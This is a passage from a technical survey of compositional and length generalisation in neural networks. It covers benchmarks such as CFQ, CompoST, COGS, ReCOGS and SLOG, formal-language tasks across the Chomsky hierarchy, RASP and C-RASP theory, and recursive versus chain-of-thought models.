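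To find out why, they trained Stanza, a program that identifies grammatical relations such as which noun is the subject of which verb, on each split. This task doesn't involve SPARQL, whose complexity accounts for some of CFQ's difficulty. Models do better when they output a compressed query that follows the question more closely. Stanza identified every relation between content words in 99.9% of test questions on the random split, and in 96.6%, 71.4% and 56.8% on the three MCD splits. Divergence affected its accuracy less than that of the semantic parsers. Stanza did worst on the third split, whereas the Universal Transformer did worst on the second.

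A few constructions caused most of Stanza's errors. One family consists of questions like "Was an art director of Palm County a person?", in which "was" is followed by two noun phrases. The training sets of the second and third splits lacked three closely related patterns of this type. The first split's training set contained one of the three, and Stanza had no particular trouble with the other two on that split. When Goodwin and colleagues removed every test question containing any of seven difficult constructions, which was more than half of the test set, the score on the third split rose from 56.8% to 93.1%. The divergence score adds up thousands of compounds, and evidently doesn't indicate which of them will be hard for a model or whether the training set contains something similar enough to help.

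Compound divergence values from different datasets are even harder to compare. At a divergence of around 0.2, networks still scored close to 100% on SCAN but not on CFQ. Near the maximum divergence, the Transformer scored lower on SCAN (1.1%) than on CFQ (17.9%).

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found the opposite of the original correlation. They generated 120 variants of SCAN's training data, some with up to 90 invented verbs that behave like "walk", while "jump" still appeared only by itself. The extra verbs raised accuracy on new uses of "jump" from near zero to as high as 93%. But because the test set never changed, each extra verb also made the training data less similar to the test set. Accuracy therefore rose with compound divergence, with a correlation of 0.94.

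Moisio and colleagues think this contradicts the 2019 finding. It shows that a test with high divergence need not be hard. However, their variants also differ in atom divergence, which Keysers and colleagues had kept close to zero. If at least a tenth of the rule applications in training involve verbs that never occur in the test, the atom divergence is at least 0.05, above the 0.02 limit. The two results are compatible if divergence predicts difficulty when researchers split one fixed pool of examples in different ways, but not when they change the pool.

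*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), for example, uses a similar measure, which compares how often the components of a task appear in each position and each pairing in the training and test data. Its divergence values also correlate with model performance.

### Data without a known grammar

The original method works only if researchers know which rules produced each example, and they don't know this for questions that people wrote. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, avoid this problem by looking only at the target query, which is in a formal language with a known structure. In GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms in the query and "longest(river)" is a compound. The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps pairs of examples between training and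 test as long as this raises the compound divergence.

This method controls the atoms more loosely. Every atom in the queries has to appear in training at least once, but its frequency can differ between the training and test sets. The method also doesn't track whether a question's wording is new, so a test question may combine a familiar query with phrasing the model has never seen. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) still uses these GeoQuery splits, and *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) the MCD splits of SCAN.

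In machine translation, researchers have to decide what counts as an atom. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) applies the method to Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament, and computes the divergence on the source sentences. *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023) treats morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, as atoms and whole words as compounds. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, even if both had the same compound divergence.

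CFQ leaves out a difficulty found in real databases, because its rules specify how each phrase maps to a Freebase property. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) notes that in an open database, translating a question into a query may require a property the model has never seen or a chain of several properties. An error there may come from not knowing the database rather than from failing to combine familiar parts.

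### Pretrained models and CompoST

Calculating the divergence requires the training set, which outsiders rarely know in full for a pretrained language model. Researchers can still calculate it from the examples they supply themselves, but the result may be far too high. In the two-compound example, the divergence was 0.87 when B was absent from training, but it would be 0.65 if B made up one in a million of the training compounds. The measure is most sensitive to whether a compound is rare or absent, and nobody can check that in a large web corpus.

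Prompting a pretrained model is also harder on CFQ than on SCAN. Mannekote reports that least-to-most prompting, which solved SCAN's length split, fell short on CFQ. This is partly because how to read a part can depend on the rest of the question, and partly because the necessary background may not fit in the model's input. A refined version from 2022 breaks the question into a tree, much as a grammatical parser would.

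In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) make sure that training covers the parts of each test question, because they can't show that the question itself is new to a pretrained model. Their questions concern DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Two of the shorter ones are "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" Together they contain everything needed for a longer question about someone who is both the spouse of Robinson's child and Malia Obama's parent.

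CompoST generates large questions of this kind along with all the smaller questions inside them. It has three datasets of 2,803 questions each. Training includes smaller questions with up to 75% of the full question's links in the easy dataset, 50% in the medium one and 25% in the hard one. The limit is never below two links, so training always shows how to join them. Queries are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned. Because F1 compares answers, a query with unusual wording can still get full marks.

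| Test F1 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model prompted with examples | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Best model given the relevant parts in its input | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored at least 0.92 on its training questions in all three datasets, so it had learned the parts. Its test score fell as the gap between training and test data grew. For the last row of the table, Schmidt and colleagues added up to ten smaller questions and their queries to the input, chosen so that together they covered the whole of the larger question. Scores on the hard dataset rose from 0.09 to 0.51, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from not recalling the right parts. But the models still often failed to combine the parts even when the input contained all of them.

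Schmidt and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that gives credit for a large question only if the model also answers all of its smaller questions correctly. The fine-tuned model scored at most 0.31. It therefore answered some large questions correctly while getting at least one of their smaller questions wrong, which is hard to explain if it builds the large query from the small ones.

CompoST does not separate the effect of new combinations from the effect of greater size. The test questions are the largest in each dataset, so a low score could reflect the same weakness that SCAN's length split exposes. On the hard dataset, the fine-tuned model scored only 0.01 on questions three links deep and three branches wide. Apart from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, the largest model tested was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest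 systems of 2026.

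## COGS and its revisions: turning sentences into logical forms

COGS is a set of English sentences, each paired with a logical formula representing its meaning. Kim and Linzen (2020) built it to cover more of English grammar than SCAN's commands do. The networks they trained scored at least 96% on familiar kinds of sentence and averaged at most 35% on new kinds. Later work traced part of this gap to when training stopped and part to how the formulas are written. A low score may therefore mean that a network lacks a rule, or that it has learned the rule but does not produce the exact string needed to score as correct.

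### How a sentence becomes a formula

The sentences come from a probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rules with a fixed chance of using each one. The formula names every thing and every event after the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The asterisk stands for "the". The eating event is x₂ because "ate" is word number two. The hedgehog is the event's agent (the one who acts), and the cake is its theme (the thing acted on).

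In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, and only in one sentence. The test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog":

*baby(x₁); *hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)

The training set has many sentences with this structure, but none with "hedgehog" in that position. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation, where a familiar word appears in a new position within a familiar structure. Of the 21 types of new sentence in COGS, 18 are lexical. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) likens them to filling in fixed templates, though some also require knowledge of the verb. For example, the training set uses "cobra" only as an agent, the role it would have in "The cobra smiled". In "The cobra froze", the cobra is the theme, because the freezing happens to it.

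The other three types are structural, which means that the structure itself is new. One of them stacks more prepositional phrases than any training sentence does. Training goes up to two, as in "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table":

*ball(x₃); *bottle(x₆); *table(x₉); see.agent(x₁, Ava) AND see.theme(x₁, x₃) AND ball.nmod.in(x₃, x₆) AND bottle.nmod.on(x₆, x₉)

Here "nmod" links a noun to the noun that modifies it. A test sentence might also include "on the floor", which adds two parts to the formula, *floor(x₁₂) and table.nmod.on(x₉, x₁₂). Test sentences have between 3 and 12 such phrases. Another structural type nests clauses in the same way ("Emma said that Noah knew that..."). The third attaches a prepositional phrase to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned", although training sentences have such phrases only on objects.

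COGS has a single training set of 24,155 examples, whereas SCAN and CFQ have a separate one for each split. A model trained on the COGS set is tested on all 21 types of generalisation, with 1,000 sentences for each, so researchers can see which types it fails on.

### The original scores

Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two LSTMs five times each, with different seeds. The last two columns below are averages of the scores they report for each type.

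| Network | Familiar kinds of sentence | All 21 new types (standard deviation) | 18 lexical types | 3 structural types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% (6) | 41% | 0% |
| LSTM reading in one direction | 99% | 32% (6) | 37% | 1% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 99% | 16% (8) | 19% | 0% |

The Transformer's accuracy varied widely across the lexical types. It got 99% on turning active verbs into passive ones, 31% on the hedgehog type and 0% on three others. Some of these failures came from a shortage of examples. When Kim and Linzen gave 100 training examples for each key word instead of one, the Transformer's overall score rose from 35% to 63%, much as extra "jump" commands had helped on SCAN. The structural types did not improve, since they don't depend on any particular word. A Transformer with nearly five times as many parameters did no better, averaging 20% with a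 standard deviation of 26 points.

The types have equal weight, so a model that solved every lexical type and no structural type would score 18/21, or about 86%. A model can therefore score in the eighties overall and still fail completely on new structures.

On the deeper nesting types, 90.3% of the errors were formulas that ended too early. Only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong position numbers. Kim and Linzen concluded that the networks had trouble with longer and deeper sentences, not just with writing numbers they had never produced before. But an unfamiliar number could also make a network stop early, so these counts don't rule out unfamiliar numbers as the cause.

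### When to stop training

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised the Transformer's score from 35% to 81% without a new kind of network. The most important change was to train for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once the error on a validation set stops falling. Their validation set came from the training distribution, where any reasonable network soon gets nearly everything right. The error then stops falling, although accuracy on the new types may still be rising. Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65%. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 had produced a score of 2.5%.

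The rest of the gain came from settings that look minor. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and adds another list for the word's position, and the relative scale of the numbers in the two lists strongly affected accuracy. Csordás and colleagues got 62% on the new types with no scaling and 80% when they scaled the position numbers down. Accuracy on familiar sentences was 100% either way, so an ordinary validation set could not have shown which setting was better.

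They also tried encoding the distance between words instead of each word's absolute position. This made almost no difference on COGS (81% against 80%) but greatly improved results on SCAN's length test. When trained on outputs of up to 26 actions, the standard Transformer improved from 30% to 72%, and a Universal Transformer with the same encoding reached 100%. With the original limit of 22 actions, both designs scored only 20%. About the same share of test commands lack the "around ... thrice" phrases missing from training, so the better encoding may have solved only the length problem. None of the changes had much effect on CFQ's high-divergence splits.

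Some of the gain to 81% may come from fitting the settings to the test, because COGS has no validation set with new kinds of sentence and Csordás and colleagues compared settings on the generalisation set itself. They ask for future benchmarks to provide a separate validation set. Still, removing a stopping rule was enough to reach 65%, so the original 35% clearly understated what the network could learn.

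None of this improved scores on the structural types. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that the improved Transformer scored 95% on the lexical types and 0% on all three structural ones.

### How the formulas are written

The same meaning can be written in many ways. Replacing x₄ with x₇ throughout a formula doesn't change its meaning, but COGS's exact-match scoring counts the result as wrong. Wu and colleagues tested how much such details matter by changing the notation or the training examples and retraining small networks from scratch, 20 times for each version.

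They began by removing symbols that carry no information. In the files, "x₃" is written as three symbols, an x, an underscore and a 3. Dropping the first two raised the Transformer's score from 62% to 81% on one of the hardest lexical types, in which a name that training shows only by itself appears as an object ("James rolled Paula"). The Transformer had probably learned to write x after a comma and tended to do so even where a name belonged. In the training formulas, a comma is followed by x 44,846 times and by "Emma", the most common name, 4,279 times. This could also explain why the networks in the original experiments did worse with names than with common nouns, which had puzzled Kim and Linzen.

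To separate depth from length in the nesting types, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the formulas. This gave the networks longer outputs and higher position numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples added, both the LSTM and the Transformer handled new depths well and beat the best published results. Much of the apparent failure to learn recursion therefore came from long outputs and unfamiliar position numbers.

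Prepositional phrases attached to subjects were harder to explain. Wu and colleagues point out that this type may be unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense. If prepositional phrases only ever follow objects in training, a learner could reasonably conclude that they can't follow subjects. The numbering adds to the problem, because these phrases always appear with high position numbers in training, whereas subjects have low ones. The table shows the results when Wu and colleagues changed some of the training sentences.

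| Added to training | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Objects moved to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") | 8% | 19% |
| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 9% | 21% |
| Phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", as subjects and objects | 55% | 25% |
| The same phrases, written in the formula like prepositional phrases | 89% | 83% |

The results support a weaker claim than Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the zeros were mostly due to the way variables are numbered. The changes in the second and third rows give the networks the missing numbers without showing a modified subject, and the scores stay at or below 21%. The large gains came from sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", which also show that a subject can have a modifier. The original training set lacked this fact, which concerns grammar rather than notation.

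ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, includes most of these changes but not the modified subjects. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any formula that matches the correct one after consistent renumbering and reordering. Both networks now got some answers right on every type, which shows that the original notation had hidden some of their abilities. On modified subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. ReCOGS is still harder than COGS overall, because the networks can no longer rely on the link between a word's position and its number, which had made parts of COGS too easy.

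A simpler notation can also lose part of the meaning. One version of COGS has no variables and writes "A cat slept" as sleep(agent=cat). Models score much better on this version, but it represents "A zebra needs to walk" as need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which could equally mean that one zebra needs another zebra to walk. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the high scores partly illusory.

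### SLOG: more new structures

Only three of the 21 generalisation types in COGS test new structures, so it provides little evidence of how models handle them. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) expands these three to 17, adding relative clauses ("the cat that froze"), questions, and clauses nested in the middle of other clauses ("the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased"). It also fixes several problems raised in earlier work. Its scoring ignores the order of the parts of a logical form and the choice of variable numbers. Its training set includes sentences with up to two levels of nesting and some with four, so three levels can be tested without exceeding the lengths seen in training. The training set also includes 100 free-standing phrases such as "the cat on the table", which show the model that these phrases don't occur only in objects.

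They tested a Transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained models (T5 and Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the AM-Parser. In the AM-Parser, a neural network labels each word and hand-written rules combine the labels into a meaning. All four scored over 99% on familiar kinds of sentence.

| SLOG test | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 types, strict exact match | 24.2% | 23.4% | 27.6% | 70.8% |
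| All 17 types, order and numbering ignored | 27.1% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% |
| Clauses nested in the middle, 3 levels | 0.0% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 100.0% |
| Clauses nested in the middle, 5–12 levels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |
| Question about an object in another clause | 4.9% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The results on the type with three levels in the middle support both readings of a low score. T5 and LLaMA scored 0% under strict exact match, but the same outputs scored 64.1% and 50.7% when order and numbering were ignored, so strict scoring had hidden what these models could do. The Transformer trained from scratch scored 0% under both rules, and neither excessive length nor the choice of numbers explains its failure.

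Length explains much of the failure at greater depths. All three Transformer-based models scored 0% whenever the correct formula was longer than any in training. But when its length was within the training range, they still got only 29% to 46% right on stacked prepositional phrases and 0% on clauses nested in the middle. This only partly fits the finding that longer training examples are enough. Li and colleagues did not add such examples, and a formula of familiar length may still need position numbers that were rare in training.

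The errors on subjects are more informative, because many of them would be wrong in any notation. For "A cat on the mat froze", the models often produced a formula in which the mat froze. They tended to connect a verb to the nearest noun, and scores dropped as other nouns came between the verb and the noun it belonged with. T5 got 97.5% right on sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat", but 9.7% on sentences like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where "the mat" comes between the verb and "a fish".

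Even so, the models may have learned a rule that the training data allow. Li and colleagues found errors consistent with attaching a prepositional phrase to whatever noun follows the verb, a rule that works for all the full sentences in training. In "Emma gave a fish to the cat on the mat", this rule puts the fish, rather than the cat, on the mat. It is unknown whether people would do better from the same evidence. Kim and Linzen note that children hear some modified subjects (13 in one collection of speech to children, compared with over 100 modified objects), and that nobody has tested learners who have heard none.

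The AM-Parser has built-in grammar rules but still fails on some structures. It had scored about 90% on COGS's structural types and is almost perfect on nesting of any depth. But it got every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" wrong, because the version Li and colleagues used can't build structures in which links between words cross. On some other questions about objects, its score ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed.

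### Results since 2024

More pretraining on grammar helps somewhat. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of this training raised T5's accuracy on sentences with five or more levels of nesting in the middle by 8 and 14 percentage points. These scores use SLOG's variable-free notation, so they are not comparable with the 0% in the table.

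A much smaller system came close to the AM-Parser's overall score. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) trained an 81,000-parameter network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. The network repeatedly updates each word's representation using those of its neighbours. It scored 67.3% on SLOG, with 100% on 11 of the 17 types and 0% on prepositional phrases attached to subjects. The title somewhat overstates the contrast with the AM-Parser, because the network learned to predict 24 grammatical categories that Wei chose and derived from the correct formulas.

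Wei's most useful finding is that a system with an intermediate score on one type of test can handle some sentence patterns perfectly and always fail on others. The system got 41.4% on questions with modified nouns. Wei sorted the 1,000 test sentences by grammatical pattern and found that the system got all 414 sentences in six patterns right and all 586 in the other four wrong. It succeeded on "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the question is about the subject, and failed on active questions about an object.

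It is less clear why it failed on those. Wei says that SLOG's training set contains no questions, as does *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026). But according to Li and colleagues, it includes object questions with simple verbs, such as "What did Emma see?" If so, a lack of questions in training can't explain the failure.

Researchers have also tested large language models on COGS. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) compares asking a model for the formula directly with asking it to reason step by step first. Another version, COGS-QL, rewrites the formulas in a simpler language for tests that put examples in the prompt. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* explains that this puts more focus on compositional skill. The simpler language also changes the task, as the experiments with notation showed, so scores on the two versions don't measure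 quite the same thing. Fu and Liu's 2026 comparison of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning still scores COGS by exact match.

LLaMA's 28.9% on modified subjects may be due to phrases like "the man in the hat said" in its pretraining text. Li and colleagues suggest that deep nesting in the middle of a sentence is a better test, since more than three levels are very rare in real text and so may be new even to a model trained on a great deal of it.

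## Formal languages, arithmetic and graph algorithms: inputs larger than any in training

SCAN's long commands and SLOG's deeply nested sentences test size, but they also change other things, such as which words occur together or which position numbers the output needs. Formal languages make it easier to change size alone. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, for example all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The same rule covers a string of five symbols and a string of 500, so researchers can train a network on short strings and test it on long ones. This measures length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs or outputs longer than any in training.

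### Tasks ordered by the memory they need

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks of this kind for *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the simplest machine that can recognise them, and each higher level requires more memory. A regular language requires only a fixed number of internal states, however long the string. A context-free language also requires a stack, a pile of symbols of which the machine can reach only the top one. A context-sensitive language requires a tape of limited length that the machine can read and write at any point. The top level requires a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape.

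Parity, the question of whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, is regular because a machine with two states can compute it for strings of any length. The machine starts in the state "even" and switches state whenever it reads a 1. On 10110, its states after each symbol are odd, odd, even, odd, odd, so the answer is "odd".

Recognising balanced brackets takes more than a fixed number of states, because the number of open brackets can grow without limit. With one kind of bracket, a counter is enough. It goes up by 1 for "(" and down by 1 for ")", and the string is balanced if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. For (()()) the count runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. With two kinds of bracket, a separate counter for each kind isn't enough, since ([)] has acceptable counts for both kinds but isn't balanced. A machine with a stack rejects ([)] because it puts "(" and then "[" on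 the stack, and the next symbol, ")", doesn't match the "[" on top. On ([]) each closing bracket matches the top symbol, which the machine removes, and the stack ends up empty.

Delétang and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, and two more RNNs, one with a stack attached and one with a tape. They trained each network on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. They scored each network by the share of output symbols it got right, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match, and counted a task as solved at 90% or more.

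| Level | Tasks | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4 | 4 solved | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Context-free | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Context-sensitive | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The recurrent networks follow the hierarchy fairly closely. On string reversal, the plain RNN scored 62.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the network with a stack scored 100%. Only the network with a tape could write a string out twice or add binary numbers, scoring 100% on both tasks. These scores are the best of ten random seeds, which is reasonable for testing whether a network can learn a task but doesn't show how often training succeeds.

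The networks' internal workings also suggest that some had learned the right algorithm. To reverse a string, the stack network pushed the symbols onto the stack and then removed them one by one. In arithmetic with brackets, it stored its running result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed.

Some tasks, such as binary multiplication, were too hard for every network. Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, and none of these designs can perform that many. The LSTM did solve one context-sensitive task, sorting, with 99.3% accuracy, because it can count how often each symbol occurs.

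The transformer fits the hierarchy worst. It scored 52.0% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, yet 91.9% on sorting, which is two levels higher. The only regular task it succeeded on requires comparing just the first and last symbols.

### Why transformers fail on longer strings

A transformer processes all its input symbols in parallel, so it usually relies on position encodings to tell their order. These are the added numbers whose scale mattered on COGS. If training strings have at most 40 symbols, the network was not trained on the encodings for positions 41 to 500. Encodings of the distance between symbols, which helped on SCAN, have a similar weakness, because longer strings contain distances that did not occur in training.

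Delétang and colleagues suspected that this was the main cause of failure. When the transformer reversed strings of 50 symbols, the values in its first layer resembled those for 40 symbols, but the values for 150 symbols were completely different. They also tried five variants, including one with no position encoding, and none solved the task.

Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain the failure on parity, because order makes no difference there and a network could do without position encodings. The other difficulty is that the two-state method updates its state once per symbol, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A transformer could instead combine all the symbols at once and then compute whether the total is odd, but it combines symbols by taking weighted averages. One extra 1 changes the average by 1/40 in a string of 40 symbols and by only 1/500 in a string of 500, so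 the later layers have to detect finer differences as strings get longer.

One remedy is to let the number of steps grow with the size of the problem. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a transformer that does this by repeating the same layers. On copying, parity and addition, it handled longer inputs better than the designs it was compared with. Another remedy is to let the network write down intermediate results and read them back, which the main experiments of Delétang and colleagues did not allow.

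### Short programs as a predictor

Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained one to count from one number to another, so that given "2 5" it should output "2 3 4 5". After training on sequences of up to 60 numbers, it was almost perfect on sequences of up to 150. During training, they packed several examples into each input and shifted them at random, so that every position encoding was trained. Untrained position encodings therefore can't explain the failures they found on other tasks.

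Their explanation uses RASP, a programming language built from operations that a transformer can perform. In their restricted version, RASP-L, each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. Programs can't contain loops, because a transformer can't repeat a layer an arbitrary number of times. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

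Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. On the counting task, for example, a network trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all.

A small change to a copying task can affect whether transformers generalise to longer strings. To copy "a c d b", a program can find the symbol it has just written in the input and write the one that follows it, so after "c" it writes "d". This rule fails for "a b a a b" because "a" is followed once by another "a" and twice by "b". The program would need to keep track of its exact position. As the conjecture predicts, transformers trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but they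 failed on longer strings made of only two symbols.

Parity allowed a more demanding test because the conjecture predicts what should fix the failure. No short program is known that gives the answer directly, but each step becomes simple if the network writes down the running result after each 1. Zhou and colleagues also labelled each input symbol with a letter so that the network could find its place. For the input a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, it writes "+" for even, then "c −", then "d +". Every network trained with these aids on strings of up to 40 symbols was perfect at 50, whereas without them accuracy was no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than those in training.

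Writing out steps doesn't always help. A short program can already find the most frequent symbol in a string, and Zhou and colleagues designed intermediate steps that would need a longer one. Accuracy on longer strings fell, as they had expected. This supports the conjecture, because the simpler theory that more reasoning text is always better would have predicted an improvement.

Ordinary addition is a harder test because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of both numbers. For example, 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1000. A RASP-L program can produce the answer from first digit to last if the digits are labelled, but the program is long. Networks trained on random numbers generalised to longer sums that needed little carrying, but not at all to sums with the longest possible carries. When Zhou and colleagues included more long carries in the training data, the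 networks succeeded on these too.

The conjecture is consistent with each of these results, but nobody could have used it to predict how long a program is too long or how many carries are enough. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable. Their programming language is also poorly suited to expressing numerical methods such as linear regression, which transformers can carry out. The gaps between training and test lengths are also modest. Writing the answer from last digit to first made addition much easier, and most networks trained on more than 40 digits then solved sums of 50 digits, a far smaller step than from 40 symbols to 500.

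### Turning the conjecture into a theorem

Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a fully defined language, C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far meet a condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare them.

A C-RASP program for one kind of bracket can count the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then count the positions where closing brackets are ahead. The string is balanced if there are no such positions and the two totals are equal at the end. In the string `())(`, the totals are equal, but closing brackets are ahead at the third position, so the program rejects it.

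Parity has no C-RASP program, since the language can compare two counts but can't test whether one count is odd. If every symbol is a 1, the task becomes possible, because the answer then depends only on the string's length, and a position encoding that alternates between two values shows whether that length is odd. This no longer works when the strings also contain 0s. The theory thus explains why transformers can learn to check brackets but fail on parity, even though parity requires only two states and no fixed number is enough for brackets.

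The guarantee concerns an idealised learner. For each input size n, the learner takes the transformers that give the right answer on every input of length up to n/2 and picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, numerical precision and similar quantities. Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough n the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs up to length n. The proof relies on there being only finitely many algorithms below a given level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs include that length.

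They also showed why the theory does not cover copying arbitrary strings. Suppose one person has the first half of an input and another has the second. For any task the guarantee covers, the first person can tell the second everything needed in a message that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A count up to 1,000, for example, fits in 10 bits. An arbitrary string of 1,000 binary symbols needs 1,000 bits, which is too many for such a message. The same argument excludes the addition of arbitrarily long numbers.

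Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, with exact-match scoring. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Of the 17 languages, the transformers generalised only on the 13 with programs. One of the four on which they failed is a language of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than "e" must be "b". A machine with two states can recognise it, because it only needs to store the latest a or b.

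Later work supports the pattern. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers can in principle express all the tasks in these comparisons, including the harder ones, so what they can express doesn't predict which ones generalise. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports tests on longer strings, with up to 200 symbols in training and 500 in testing. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell with length for the others, across different random seeds.

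The theory is much better at predicting which tasks will generalise to longer inputs than at predicting how long the training inputs must be. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, its guarantees describe what happens as training lengths keep increasing, whereas real training stops at some fixed length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, but adds that no general method can calculate the training length a task requires. A version with limited numerical precision does have a calculable bound, but it is exponential, while the networks of Huang and colleagues generalised after training on at most 50 symbols.

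### Longer traces and deeper recursion

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model get around its fixed number of layers, but the text grows with the problem. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether hiding most of that text from the model helps.

The task is to evaluate expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A chain-of-thought model writes all these steps in one text and can read everything it has written. A recursive model starts a new context for each subproblem and returns only the answer, so when it squares 4 it has no access to the rest of the expression. Both models had the same six-layer design and learned from the same worked solutions.

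In one experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the length of the full written solution, or trace, which was limited to 595 tokens in training. In another, they varied the depth of recursion, meaning how many subproblems are open at once, which was limited to 10. The table shows the length experiment.

| Trace length, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
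| Up to 0.25 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.25–0.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5–3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Most answers are single digits, so the chain-of-thought model soon did no better than guessing. With deeper recursion its accuracy declined more steadily, while the recursive model's accuracy stayed high throughout.

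Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. A model that can read the whole trace may find a simpler rule than the intended one that still fits all the training examples. They illustrate this with strings made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of these two fits the training data perfectly but is wrong for every longer example.

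The length experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, because unfamiliar positions could produce the same result. Both models learned a separate encoding for each position. Unless something in training moved the traces to later positions, the chain-of-thought model was not trained on positions much beyond 600. The recursive model rarely had this problem, since the longest single context in its training had 115 tokens and most test contexts were within that length. On the longest traces, where some contexts exceeded 115 tokens, its accuracy was 76.4%, and it rose to 85.0% when Yang and colleagues excluded those cases.

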